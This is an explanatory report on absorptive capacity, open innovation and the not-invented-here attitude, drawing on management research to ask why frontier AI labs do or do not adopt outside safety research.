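# Absorptive capacity, open innovation and how frontier AI labs take in outside safety research

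## What would it mean for an AI lab to take in outside safety work?

Firms depend on knowledge produced at universities, suppliers and competitors, but they leave a good deal of it unused. Management researchers have tried to explain why since the 1960s. One explanation is that a firm lacks the knowledge it would need to use an outside idea, which researchers call a lack of absorptive capacity. Another is that its staff think less of an idea because it came from outside, known as the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude. Both are relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because many of the people who study how to make those systems safe work elsewhere.

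The VDMA, an association of more than 3,100 German engineering companies, wanted to know whether its members could gain from asking strangers for help. It worked with some of them to pick six technical problems they had not solved, and posted these to solution providers around the world. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) reports that each problem drew nearly 20 new proposals, many of them carefully worked out and feasible. The member companies adopted none of the proposals. Their developers insisted on building their own solutions, and the association eventually shelved the initiative.

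This is good evidence that workable outside answers can go unused, but weaker evidence about why. A firm needs only one answer to a problem, so the well over 100 proposals amount to only about six decisions. If each decision had an even chance of refusal, six refusals in a row would happen about once in 64 tries, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't establish the cause. Hannen and colleagues attribute the refusals to the NIH attitude. In a write-up for Management Innovation eXchange, a website for management case studies, researchers who followed pilots of this kind described the help the projects needed from sponsors inside the firm: money and staff hours, the legal department's backing, someone to fill gaps in knowledge, and an expert check on how the firm evaluated the proposals. Some of these needs have nothing to do with attitudes toward outsiders. And since no firm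 adopted a proposal, the judgement that many would have worked was never tested in a finished product.

### Four stages of uptake

A frontier lab here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside safety work is any method, test, finding or proposed rule that is intended to make AI safer and comes from outside the lab. This includes work from rival labs, so a safety technique that Anthropic publishes is outside work for OpenAI.

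Outside safety work could be a research method, such as a university group's technique for working out what a model is computing internally. It could be a test, such as a nonprofit's questions for measuring how much accurate information a model can give about making pathogens. It could also be a finding, such as that a particular style of prompt gets a chatbot to answer requests it normally refuses, or a proposed rule, such as that a lab must let outside evaluators examine each new model before release.

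Saying that a lab has "adopted" work like this can mean several things, so this report divides uptake into four stages: noticed, tested, used on a deployed model, and made routine. A lab has noticed the finding about prompts, for example, when someone whose job it affects has read it and understands it. The lab has tested the finding when staff have tried those prompts on the lab's own models. It has used the finding when it has changed a model that the public can use, say by training the model to resist the prompts or by adding a filter that catches them. The finding has become routine when every new model goes through the same check before release and nobody has to argue for it again.

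The scale needs a small adjustment to fit a proposed rule. Testing a rule might mean trying it on one unreleased model. The rule is in use once the lab follows it for a released model, and it is routine once it is standing policy and a named person is responsible for applying it.

An idea can slip back down the scale, as when a lab runs an outside test for one model and drops it for the next. A lab may also rebuild an outside method, improve it and rename it. That still counts as uptake, because the scale tracks the idea, not who gets credit for it. A method does not count if the lab's staff came up with the idea on their own, but outsiders can find it very hard to tell which happened.

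The VDMA proposals clearly reached the first stage, since developers turned them down, and clearly never reached the third.

### Open innovation, inbound and outbound

The VDMA was trying out what Chesbrough (2003), in *The Era of Open Innovation*, had already called open innovation. Companies that practice it draw on outside ideas and also put their own research to work outside their current business. One of his examples was Cisco, the network equipment maker, which got the technology it needed by partnering with promising start-ups or investing in them. He noted the irony that veterans of Lucent, a competitor with a famous research arm, had founded some of those start-ups.

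Inbound open innovation means deliberately bringing outside knowledge into a firm, and outbound open innovation means deliberately letting the firm's own knowledge out. The outbound routes in Work&Place's *Open Innovation* include licensing a technology, spinning off a new company, forming a joint venture and contributing a project to an open commons. Researchers and managers understand outbound open innovation less well than inbound.

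Dahlander, Gann and Wallin (2021), in *How open is innovation?*, revisit a scheme that splits each direction again by whether money changes hands. Taking in knowledge without paying for it is "sourcing", as when a lab reads a university's paper and tries out the method. Paying for it is "acquiring", as when a lab hires a testing company to probe a model. Letting others use knowledge for free is "revealing", as when a lab publishes its safety research, and charging for it is "selling". Much outside safety work is free to read, so the price of an idea will rarely stop a lab from using it, but the staff time needed to make it work might.

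Inbound open innovation sometimes works very well. Piller (2021), in *Not Invented Here*, a lecture on why people reject outside knowledge, began with a success, the launch of Nivea's Black & White deodorant. The company listened to what consumers said about deodorants, and the project drew on a network of outside partners to solve the technical problem. After nine months the product had reached almost twice as many consumers as the most successful earlier deodorant launches had reached after twelve. (The figure comes from the company, and Piller had modified the case slightly for teaching.)

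Stories like that one filled the early research. The original 2010 paper *How open is innovation?* reviewed the field and found that most work focused on the benefits of openness and missed its costs. Most research relied on case studies of a few successes, and few studies used large datasets covering several industries. The man who introduced the concept of open innovation later discussed failures too. In *Twenty Years of Open Innovation*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he called it surprising that the biggest barriers were inside the organization.

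One internal condition that researchers measured early is how long a team has worked together. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980), a working paper that became *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), studied 50 project groups at one American corporate research site. It found that managers gave the lowest ratings to groups whose members had averaged five years or more on the project. Among groups past two and a half years, longer tenure also went with less contact with professionals outside the company. Team age cannot explain which ideas a young, fast-growing lab rejects, because few of its teams have been together that long and because the same team can accept one idea and reject another on the same day.

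### Five reasons an idea goes unused

The explanation has to be something that varies from idea to idea. Hannen and colleagues list several candidates from earlier research besides the NIH attitude: the cost of absorbing the knowledge and dealing with its supplier, worries about intellectual property, technical incompatibility, and the risk of an unproven idea. For a frontier lab, it is more useful to sort the candidates into five reasons, according to what would have to change before the lab used the idea.

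The lab may lack the absorptive capacity to understand the idea. Its staff may read the paper but be unable to tell whether it matters, or to get the method to work. For instance, a lab full of machine-learning engineers may have nobody who can judge a proposal modelled on how regulators certify aircraft.

Staff may also reject an idea they understand perfectly well because they dislike where it came from. Piller collected remarks from companies, including one about research employees who felt that asking others for a solution "would just prove that I'm too stupid". The test is whether the same proposal would have passed if a colleague had made it. If so, the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude is at work. If not, there is another reason for the refusal, even if people were rude about the outsider.

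Very often, a lab probably never evaluates a given piece of outside safety work. Attention is scarce in every organization, and Dahlander and colleagues argue that open innovation has made it scarcer, because a firm that invites ideas from everywhere has to read them. Firms cope by filtering. Some run competitions in several rounds, some let a crowd vote, and some refuse to talk to anyone who doesn't hold a patent. Researchers have also used data from the toy company LEGO to study software that picks out promising ideas, though software trained on past ideas may have trouble recognizing a new one. All of these filters save time, but they can also discard a good idea for a reason unrelated to its merit. Labs very likely have filters too. A paper at a well-known conference or a friend on the lab's staff plausibly helps a safety researcher get a hearing, as a patent helps an inventor.

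A lab can also understand an idea, have nothing against its source, and still reject it because it doesn't pay. Safety work is more likely to be rejected for this reason than anything in the VDMA case. A better machine component earns money for the company that installs it, whereas a test that delays a release costs the lab revenue, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Such a refusal can make sense for the lab and still be bad for everyone else. More expertise or a warmer attitude to outsiders won't reverse it, but a change in the law, in what customers demand, or in the cost of the method might.

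The remaining possibility is that the lab is right to refuse because the idea is bad. This is easy to forget because research on the not-invented-here attitude tends to start from cases where the outside idea looked good. A method that works on a small model in a university may fail on a large commercial one, and a test may measure something other than what its designers intended, so a lab that took in everything would do worse than one that chose well. Anyone who blames a refusal on a lab's ignorance or pride first has to show that the idea would have worked, and for outside safety work that is often the hardest part of the argument.

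| Why the lab does not use the idea | What would change the outcome | Which research covers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cannot understand it | Staff who know the field | Absorptive capacity |
| It dislikes the source | The same idea from a colleague | The NIH attitude |
| It never gives it attention | Someone with the time and the job to look | Studies of attention and search |
| It finds it unprofitable | Different costs, laws or customers | The economics of who profits from knowledge |
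| It rightly judges it bad | A better idea | None needed, since nothing has gone wrong |

From outside, all five reasons look alike because the lab doesn't use the idea in any of these cases. The stage at which an idea stopped gives a partial clue. If nobody at the lab noticed it, it can't have failed on its merits there, and dislike of the source is also an unlikely explanation unless staff avoid that source altogether. If the lab tested the idea carefully and then stopped, a lack of understanding becomes less likely, and cost or a real defect becomes more likely. If staff noticed the idea but never tested it, any of the five reasons could explain why, including a real defect, since experts sometimes correctly dismiss a bad proposal after ten minutes' reading. The reasons also combine. Staff who can't follow a paper may find it convenient to say that its authors don't understand how real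 systems work, and an engineer who expects no reward for adopting an outside method will give it less attention.

Each theory thus covers only part of the table, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI companies, from places like German machine builders and an American corporate laboratory around 1980. Applying that evidence to frontier labs is an inference, and it probably understates some obstacles and overstates others. The VDMA's members had chosen the problems themselves and asked for answers, whereas much outside safety work reaches labs that did not ask for it. Accepting an outside rule also restricts a lab more than accepting an outside component restricts a developer. Both differences should make refusal more common at labs than in engineering firms. On the other hand, labs employ many researchers who routinely read outside papers, so failure to understand is probably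 a smaller obstacle for them, at least for ideas expressed in the language of machine learning.

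## How does a firm's existing knowledge limit what it can learn from outside?

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the standard work on this question, Cohen and Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A firm can have one part of the ability without the rest. For example, a lab's staff might see that a new result in cryptography matters to them but be unable to follow the proof, or they might follow the proof but not know how to use the result in a product.

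The phrase "commercial ends" fits machine tools better than safety work, because much safety work earns a lab nothing directly. For AI labs, it is more useful to ask whether they apply the knowledge at all, regardless of what they gain.

### People learn what is close to what they know

Cohen and Levinthal started from the psychology of memory. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so someone with more of the relevant concepts learns faster. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first programming language, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant.

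People learn best when new material is close to what they already know, so expertise changes slowly. Research on learning suggested that people who stop practicing a type of problem before mastering it carry very little over to the next type, so a lab probably can't make up for missing expertise with an afternoon seminar. When nobody can predict which field the next useful idea will come from, people with varied backgrounds have an advantage, because the idea is more likely to connect with something they know.

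Firms acquire most of this knowledge as a by-product of their ordinary work. Doing its own research makes a company better at using other people's research, and running a factory makes it better at spotting improvements to factories. But the by-product only covers subjects close to the firm's current work. To learn about anything further away, the firm has to spend money on learning for its own sake, and Cohen and Levinthal thought this option might not occur to its managers. In an AI lab, this would mean that engineers learn a great deal about how training goes wrong just by training models, and so can easily pick up outside work on that subject, but learn nothing from their daily work about how a nuclear regulator reviews a reactor design.

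### Why one expert is rarely enough

A firm can employ somebody who understands an outside idea and still fail to use it, because the person who reads the research is often not the person who would have to change the product. A firm's absorptive capacity therefore depends both on what its employees can each absorb and on how well they share that knowledge with each other.

Some firms rely on gatekeepers, employees who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues. The idea goes back to research from the 1970s, some of it by Thomas Allen. A gatekeeper is most useful when the outsiders' expertise differs a lot from the staff's. If the outside work is close to their own, staff can read it themselves, and the gatekeeper mainly saves them time.

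However, the gatekeeper's colleagues need some background too. For example, a lab might hire a specialist in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers specified. She reads a new paper and sees that its method could check part of the software that controls what the lab's AI agents may do. The engineers who maintain that software have never written a formal specification. They can follow her summary, but they can't estimate how much work the method would take or see where else in their code it might apply. She doesn't know their code well enough to do this for them, so the paper has no effect on the lab's work.

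Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a central gatekeeper works well when technology is changing quickly and unpredictably. If nobody knows in advance which team could use a piece of outside knowledge, the firm does better to expose many of its people to outside work directly than to send everything through one person. AI research changes about as quickly and unpredictably as any field. It also helps if employees know who has which expertise, inside the firm and outside it.

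When everyone on a team shares the same specialized vocabulary and assumptions, they can talk to each other very efficiently, but they may be unable to make sense of knowledge that outsiders express in different terms. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this could explain why Katz and Allen found less outside communication in groups that had been together longer. On this reading, the groups talked less to outsiders because they had become so good at talking to each other that talking to anyone else was comparatively hard work, not necessarily because they had grown proud.

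Ideally, the knowledge of a firm's staff partly overlaps, with enough in common for people to understand each other and enough difference for them to notice different things. Cohen and Levinthal pointed to Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often for several years. They thought the length mattered because superficial knowledge of many areas would not be enough.

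In their view, a firm can buy the capacity it lacks only to a limited extent, whether by hiring people or paying consultants. Much of the knowledge needed to use an outside idea is about the firm's own routines, its peculiar needs and who is responsible for what, and nobody can learn that before joining. They cite a 1982 study which found that new technical staff took a considerable time to integrate, particularly those working on products and processes. They also quote a defence of AT&T's decision to keep Bell Labs inside the company, which argued that its researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's problems. A professor who joins a frontier lab to work on safety would presumably face the same delay, because she would know the field but still have to learn how the lab trains and releases its models.

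### Lockout

Knowing a field makes the next development in it easier to learn and helps a firm judge which early results are worth following up. From these two effects, Cohen and Levinthal derived an extreme case they called lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again take in new knowledge from it, however valuable that knowledge becomes.

Suppose a lab closes its only team in some branch of safety research because the branch looks unpromising. Two years later, outsiders publish an early result suggesting that it will work. The people who would have understood its significance have left, so the lab's opinion of the field does not change. After another two years, the value of the work is obvious even to non-specialists. By then the lab would have to learn four years of results that build on one another, and it may reasonably decide that catching up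 would take too much work. Closing the team may have been a mistake, but even that decision may have looked sensible at the time.

Cohen and Levinthal illustrated lockout with examples but did not test for it. One example is Monsanto's decision to stop making a type of silicon, which the political economist Robert Reich feared was irreversible because each generation of the technology built on the last. Another is the calculator industry, where some firms went out of business when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. Both cases fit the idea, although a calculator company might also have failed because its factories were unsuited to electronics.

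More outside knowledge won't necessarily help a firm with low absorptive capacity catch up. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel (2015) apply the theory to countries behind the technological frontier and conclude that where absorptive capacity is low enough, extra outside knowledge may not increase the private incentive to catch up. If the same holds for AI companies, outside researchers can't count on reaching a lab by publishing more papers in a field it has abandoned.

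Lockout ends if the firm goes bankrupt. Cohen and Levinthal noted that firms can ignore technical opportunities for long only if competition allows it, and that firms that do so in an industry like semiconductors seem not to survive. AI labs compete fiercely, but mostly over what their models can do. A lab that knew nothing about some branch of safety research could probably keep selling its products, at least until something went badly wrong. Lockout from a safety field may therefore last longer than lockout from a field that customers care about.

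Cohen and Levinthal argued that the not-invented-here syndrome, which looks like prejudice against outsiders, may at times reflect lockout. The rejected ideas may be too far from what the firm knows for its staff to appreciate them, in which case the syndrome "may be pathological behavior only in retrospect". The refusal looks foolish once the idea has succeeded elsewhere, but the staff had no good way of seeing its value at the time.

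Asking whether staff would have accepted the same idea from a colleague doesn't cleanly separate lockout from dislike of outsiders. A colleague would also explain the idea in the firm's vocabulary and relate it to the firm's problems, and staff might accept it for that reason. A cleaner comparison would keep the wording identical and change only the author's name.

### A model of how much gets in

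A year earlier the same two researchers had put their argument into a formal model, in a paper called *Innovation and Learning: The Two Faces of R&D*. The two faces are that research produces new knowledge and also makes a firm better at using knowledge that others have produced. One way to write the model is

$$K = R + a(R, d) \times (sC + U)$$

Here K is the technical knowledge that the firm ends up with, and R is its own research. C is its rivals' research, and s is the share of that research that leaks out. U is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities and government laboratories. The important term is a, the fraction of the outside knowledge that the firm uses. It lies between 0 and 1, rises with the firm's own research, and falls with d, the difficulty of learning in that field. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) uses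 the same form for the part about rivals.

In a hypothetical example, two firms have access to the same 100 units of outside knowledge, but one does 10 units of its own research and the other does 30.

| Type of field | Share absorbed with 10 units of own research | Share absorbed with 30 units | Total knowledge with 10 units | Total knowledge with 30 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to learn | 80% | 90% | 90 | 120 |
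| Hard to learn | 20% | 50% | 30 | 80 |
| Nearly impossible to learn | 1% | 2% | 11 | 32 |

In the easy field, the 20 extra units of research bring in 10 more units of outside knowledge. In the hard field they bring in 30 more, which is more than the research itself produced. So the harder a subject is to learn, the more research a firm must do itself before it can use others' findings, even if they are all free to read.

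The last row of the table contradicts an assumption in Cohen and Levinthal's original model, that greater difficulty always makes a firm's own research more useful for absorbing knowledge. Leahy and Neary object that this can't hold at the highest levels of difficulty, because when knowledge is nearly impossible to absorb, a bit more research hardly helps. They also criticize the model because the fraction depends only on the firm's own research and not on how much research its rivals do. This is a serious limitation for AI. According to the formula, a firm that can use a fifth of 100 papers would also use a fifth of 10,000, even though its staff have no more time to read them.

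According to Cohen and Levinthal, how hard a field is to learn depends on its complexity, how fast it moves, how far new findings build on old ones, and how much of the knowledge people have written down. They particularly emphasize whether the knowledge is targeted, meaning that its producers had the receiving firm's needs in mind. A supplier who designs a part for a particular customer produces targeted knowledge, whereas a university department doing basic research usually doesn't. In AI safety, a contractor's report on the weaknesses of one lab's chatbot is far more targeted than a theorem about how idealized agents reason.

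Cohen and Levinthal add that an innovation will spread faster if it comes built into equipment than if its users need expertise of their own. By the same logic, a lab needs less expertise to use safety research released as working software than research released only as a paper.

### Does learning from rivals encourage research?

The model also bears on how much research firms choose to do. Appropriability is the degree to which a firm captures the profit from its knowledge. Patents, secrecy and getting to market first all raise it. The conventional view was that leaks discourage research, since a firm won't pay for discoveries that its competitors can copy. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that leaks also encourage research, because the more knowledge leaks from a firm's rivals, the more the firm gains from having researchers who can use it.

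This would explain why companies pay for basic research even when most of the results become public. They may want the background knowledge to quickly exploit a discovery made elsewhere or catch up with a competitor who has made a major advance. It also implies that a company that joins a research consortium still needs its own staff who can use the results. Similarly, an in-house safety team might be worth paying for at an AI lab even if outsiders made most of the important discoveries.

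Whether the need to learn increases research spending is less certain. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, notes that the 1989 analysis worked out only the first-order effects and relied on numerical simulations for the rest. He modeled two competing firms that anticipate each other's decisions and found that the need for absorptive capacity raises research only if the market is small or the learning effect is weak. Otherwise both firms cut back. One reason is that a firm good at learning from its rivals gives them less reason to do research, which leaves less to learn. Grünfeld disputes the prediction about spending but accepts that firms need research of their own to use other people's.

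### What the test measured

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on American manufacturers in the 1970s. They combined government data on sales and research spending with a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven scientific fields were to technical progress in their line of business. The sample had 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business.

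The test was indirect. Basic science is less targeted than applied science, so it is harder for a firm to learn from. If firms do research partly to learn, they should raise their research spending more when the useful outside knowledge comes from basic science. The results fit this prediction. In one set of estimates, covering the 1,302 business units with research spending to analyze, each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with research spending that was higher by 0.189 percent of sales. For an applied science, spending was lower by 0.080 percent of sales. Because the prediction was about the difference between these figures, the negative one is no reason to think that useful applied science reduces research. The difference was statistically significant under each method of estimation.

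The individual fields followed the same pattern except for computer science, which was classed as applied but had an effect like that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that computer science was moving so fast that firms needed more research just to keep up. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result.

They also compared sources of knowledge. The link with research spending was strongest for universities, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. They had already ranked the sources in this order, from least to most targeted, but some differences between adjacent sources were not statistically significant. Leaks discouraged research less in industries that depended more on basic science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where more knowledge leaked out.

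The main weakness of this evidence is that it measures what firms spent on research, not what they absorbed. Industries that draw on basic science could spend more for another reason, such as each discovery being worth more to them. Cohen and Levinthal remark that an advance in knowledge is likely to bring much larger improvements in semiconductors than in steel, but they left this kind of difference out of their 1990 model. Managers may also set research budgets without considering what their firms could learn from outsiders.

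Leahy and Neary list later studies that come closer to observing the benefits. The one they find most persuasive, Wakelin (1998), used one dataset to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure research leaking from other firms. The innovators' exports responded more to the leaked research. Another study found that local firms gained most from nearby foreign-owned companies when the technological gap between them was smallest. These findings are decent support for the general claim that firms that know more get more from outside. They offer little evidence about which particular ideas a firm will understand, and none of them come from AI companies.

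### Understanding an idea and acting on it

Later researchers thought the original concept lumped too much together. Zahra and George's *Absorptive capacity* (2002) separated potential capacity from realized capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge. Realized capacity is the ability to transform and exploit that knowledge, so that the firm does something differently.

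The distinction between potential and realized capacity fits frontier labs well because different teams often handle research and products. A lab's researchers might be able to reproduce any newly published attack on chatbots within a week, while its released models stay vulnerable for months because the team that maintains them has other priorities. Such a lab has plenty of potential capacity but little realized capacity. Giving its researchers a way to change the product might help, but hiring more of them to read papers wouldn't.

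However, if "low realized capacity" just means that a firm understood an idea and didn't use it, the term describes the outcome without explaining it. The lab in the example might have been able to fix its models but decided that the fix would annoy customers. To show that capacity was the problem, one would need evidence that the lab tried to use the idea.

Zahra and George added activation triggers, events inside or outside a firm that prompt it to look for new knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal had earlier argued that firms with little absorptive capacity tend to start looking after something has gone wrong, such as a fall in profits. Firms with more capacity, such as their examples Hewlett-Packard and Sony, keep looking even when business is good, because they can see what they are missing. Each habit reinforces itself, since a firm that rarely looks learns little about what there is to find.

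For an AI lab, a trigger might be a public failure of one of its models or a new law. A trigger motivates the lab but doesn't give it new understanding, so after an accident the lab will probably begin with the kinds of solution its staff already know how to judge.

Lane and Lubatkin (1998) questioned whether a firm has a general absorptive capacity. They argued that how well a firm learns from a source depends on how similar the two are in what they know, how they are organized and which problems they consider important. If they are right, a frontier lab should find it far easier to learn from a rival lab than from a law school, even if the law school's idea is simpler.

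Todorova and Durisin (2007) objected to the order of the steps in Zahra and George's model. They restored recognizing the value of knowledge as a separate step, and argued that transforming knowledge is an alternative to assimilating it rather than a later step. A firm can assimilate an idea that fits the way its people already think. If the idea doesn't fit, they have to change how they think before they can use it. For example, a better filter for harmful requests fits the way AI labs already work, but a proposal that developers should have to prove a model safe before they continue training it may not, however technically skilled the staff are. Todorova and Durisin also added power to the model, because new knowledge can strengthen some people in a firm and threaten others.

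### How would anyone measure it?

These refinements made the concept richer and harder to measure. *Conceptuación y medición del constructo capacidad de absorción*, a Spanish-language article on defining and measuring the concept, points out that most theorists describe absorptive capacity as a complex process, but empirical studies treat it as a single variable based on how much knowledge a firm has. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, examined 289 papers from 14 journals and complained that researchers had reified the concept, treating an abstraction as if it were a solid thing. They traced this to five assumptions behind the research and thought it had stifled progress.

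In the theory, absorptive capacity is specific to a field, so research spending is a poor measure of it for frontier AI labs. A lab that spends billions on training models may still have nobody who understands, say, how hospitals investigate fatal mistakes. The number of staff who have worked in the relevant field would be a better measure, though it wouldn't show whether anyone listens to them.

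Two later reviews respond to the problem without defending the old measures. Volberda and colleagues, in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* (2010), used citations to map the literature and found that researchers had concentrated on tangible results and neglected individuals and the design of organizations. They proposed a model that connects these levels. Lewin and colleagues, in *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* (2011), counted more than 10,000 publications that cite the concept, and observed that with very few exceptions the routines behind it "remain a black box". They proposed studying both the routines for creating knowledge inside the firm and those for finding and taking in knowledge from outside.

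This is a better starting point, because an outsider can at least ask a lab whether a particular routine exists, such as whether somebody has the job of reading new work on a given kind of failure and can get an experiment run. But Lewin and colleagues say that the routines firms practice are specific to each firm, so two labs might handle the same paper differently and be equally good at using it. They describe their proposal as a first step toward a measure.

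## Why do people reject outside ideas they could use?

People sometimes reject outside ideas that they understand and could use. Antons and Piller (2015), in *Opening the black box of "not invented here"*, attribute such refusals to the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude. They define it as an individual's negative attitude toward knowledge that the individual regards as external to their own group because it comes from another field, another organization or unit, or another part of the world.

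On this definition, individual employees have the attitude, and a company has it only in the sense that many employees, or a few powerful ones, do. The attitude does harm when it biases a decision, so that someone uses less outside knowledge than would be good for the firm. A person can hold the attitude and still decide well, for instance by forcing themselves to check the idea properly.

The definition is also broader than the name suggests, because it covers prejudice against other departments and fields. An engineer who distrusts anything from her own company's marketing department has an NIH attitude. So does a machine-learning researcher who assumes that criminologists have nothing to teach her about misuse. She would probably dismiss a criminologist's idea even if a colleague proposed it. Asking whether staff would have accepted the same proposal from a colleague therefore reveals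 prejudice against other organizations but not against other fields.

Hannen and colleagues describe a negative attitude toward outside ideas as a rule of thumb that spares people the effort of evaluating them. Someone who is sure that university results never carry over to large models can skip many papers and will usually lose nothing by it.

### What people gain by saying no

Antons and Piller list five functions that the attitude can have for the person who holds it.

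The ego-defensive function protects people's opinion of themselves. An engineer who has to build a foreign company's technology into her own design may feel that this casts doubt on her skill, and she can avoid that feeling by finding fault with the technology.

The social-adjustive function does the same for a group. Hannen and colleagues give the example of a carmaker's combustion engineers, who have a reason to think badly of electric motors because their group's standing depends on combustion engines.

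The value-expressive function lets people show what they stand for, as when an environmentalist rejects ideas that involve potentially toxic materials. This example doesn't fit the definition very well, because she objects to the toxicity and would presumably object just as much if her own team had suggested the material.

The knowledge function keeps people's beliefs consistent. People notice and remember information that agrees with what they already think, so a researcher who believes a safety technique won't work may read ten papers on it and remember only the three in which it failed.

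The utilitarian function is about rewards. Someone who comes up with a solution gets to feel clever and may get promoted, but someone who adopts another person's solution often gets neither reward.

How to overcome the rejection depends on which function it serves. A lab that paid its staff a bonus for adopting outside methods might change the mind of an engineer who sees no reward in doing so, but the bonus would do much less for one who feels that the outside method makes her look incompetent.

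### From one reader to a whole company

An idea has to get past many people before a company uses it, and each of them may be biased. Hannen and colleagues describe where the bias acts using a four-step framework of organizational learning that Crossan and colleagues published in 1999. First, one person perceives that there is something to learn (intuiting). That person and their group then work out what it means for them (interpreting). Next, groups change what they do in a coordinated way (integrating). Finally, the company builds the change into its rules, systems and routines (institutionalizing). These steps roughly match the four stages of uptake (noticed, tested, used and made routine), although a group can interpret an idea without testing it.

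Hannen and colleagues illustrate the steps with an imaginary manufacturer. An engineer with a low opinion of gluing looks for better ways to join metal parts and never notices that modern adhesives might work. A colleague suggests them, but the group dismisses the idea. A team elsewhere in the company adopts adhesives successfully, but the other plants keep welding. Eventually top management decides to change the standard process. Site managers, afraid of losing influence, argue that the change would demand too much of the workforce, and the plan is postponed.

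Bias compounds across the four steps because each step receives only the ideas that passed the one before. If a company without bias passes 80 percent of good ideas at each step, about 41 percent survive all four. If bias lowers the rate to 60 percent, about 13 percent survive.

Hannen and colleagues also argue that bias does the most damage at the beginning. Multiplying the pass rates doesn't support this, since a lower rate reduces the final number of ideas equally at any step. A better argument is that early losses go unnoticed, so nobody can ask for the decision to be reconsidered. A group that hears about a paper from someone who thought it weak will also tend to start from that judgement. People who keep turning down outside work may come to think less of it, which makes the next refusal easier.

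But there is also a reason to expect the opposite. An idea can get noticed if just one open-minded person reads it, but to become routine it needs the agreement of particular people, any of whom may be able to stop it. A frontier lab with hundreds of researchers probably has someone who is open to almost any technical idea, but it may have only one person in charge of the release process. Hannen and colleagues did not measure how many ideas a company loses at each step, so the question is open.

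### Are rivals' ideas the hardest to accept?

If people reject ideas to protect their self-esteem, they should object most to ideas that invite an unflattering comparison. Hussinger and Wastyn (2016), in *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*, derived this prediction from social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Employees find it painful to admit that a competitor has a better idea because the competitor is good at the same things as their firm, but they can admire a university or supplier that is good at something else without thinking less of themselves. Hussinger and Wastyn also expected stronger resistance in successful firms, because people identify more with a group that does well.

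In a 2011 working-paper version of the study, Hussinger and Wastyn used survey responses from 905 German manufacturers. Ninety of the firms reported that internal resistance had caused them to delay, cancel or never start innovation projects between 2000 and 2002. Firms also reported where they had got the outside knowledge behind their new products and processes. Hussinger and Wastyn estimated how the chance of resistance varied with the source of that knowledge, allowing for differences such as firm size, age and industry.

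Taking in outside knowledge in general had no statistically significant effect on resistance. The results by source are below. A positive number means that firms using the source were more likely to report resistance, and the standard error, in brackets, shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Source of the knowledge | All 905 firms | 230 most profitable firms | 675 other firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
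| Competitors | 0.27 (0.13) | 0.79 (0.35) | 0.19 (0.15) |
| Customers and suppliers | 0.10 (0.14) | −0.67 (0.39) | 0.24 (0.17) |
| Universities and other research institutions | 0.02 (0.15) | 0.52 (0.36) | −0.06 (0.18) |

Only the two estimates for competitors in the first two columns are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Hussinger and Wastyn estimate the effect across all firms as a 35 percent increase in the likelihood of resistance. Since only about a tenth of firms reported any resistance, this is presumably a relative increase, from perhaps 10 firms in a hundred to 13 or 14. Successful firms were more prone to resistance only when the knowledge came from competitors.

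This evidence is weaker than it looks because the result for successful firms depends on around 18 companies, the roughly 8 percent of the most profitable firms that reported resistance. The estimates are also uncertain enough that the difference between successful and other firms could be due to chance. Among successful firms, the estimate for universities is also positive and hard to distinguish from the one for competitors, so the data don't show that successful companies welcome academic ideas.

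The survey also didn't measure the NIH attitude directly. Hussinger and Wastyn acknowledge that they could not see which projects used outside knowledge or which ones met resistance. A firm might have copied a competitor's product without any trouble and met resistance over something else. And the survey counted competitors' knowledge only if it had led to a new product or process, so every firm in that group had managed to use some of it. At most, then, the study shows that competitors' ideas cause resistance within firms that end up using them.

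If the finding holds for AI, frontier labs should have trouble adopting each other's safety methods, since the labs are successful and constantly compare themselves with one another. But absorptive capacity should make adoption easier, since a rival lab's methods should be the easiest outside methods for staff to understand.

### Problem solvers and solution seekers

Lifshitz-Assaf (2018), in *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, followed research and development staff while the agency experimented with open innovation. This gave a closer view of what engineers think when an outsider solves their problem, which company surveys can't show. The work took place in NASA's Space Life Science Directorate (Griffith, *Solution-Seeker or Problem-Solver*). NASA opened 14 of its problems to the public. More than 3,000 people from 30 countries took part, and participants solved four of the problems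 within three months, according to *From problem solvers to solution seekers*, an account of the research.

Some staff resisted fiercely. In its summary of the study, the Academy of Management (2022) explains that open innovation threatened their identity as "problem solvers". They had trained for years to find answers themselves, and the agency now wanted them to get answers from outsiders. According to Hannen and colleagues, this group developed a strong not-invented-here (NIH) attitude and did not absorb the outside solutions.

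Other scientists and engineers redefined their job as finding a good answer, wherever it might be, and began to call themselves "solution seekers". According to *A Study of NASA Scientists Shows How to Overcome Barriers*, some urged their colleagues to care less about how they did their work and more about why.

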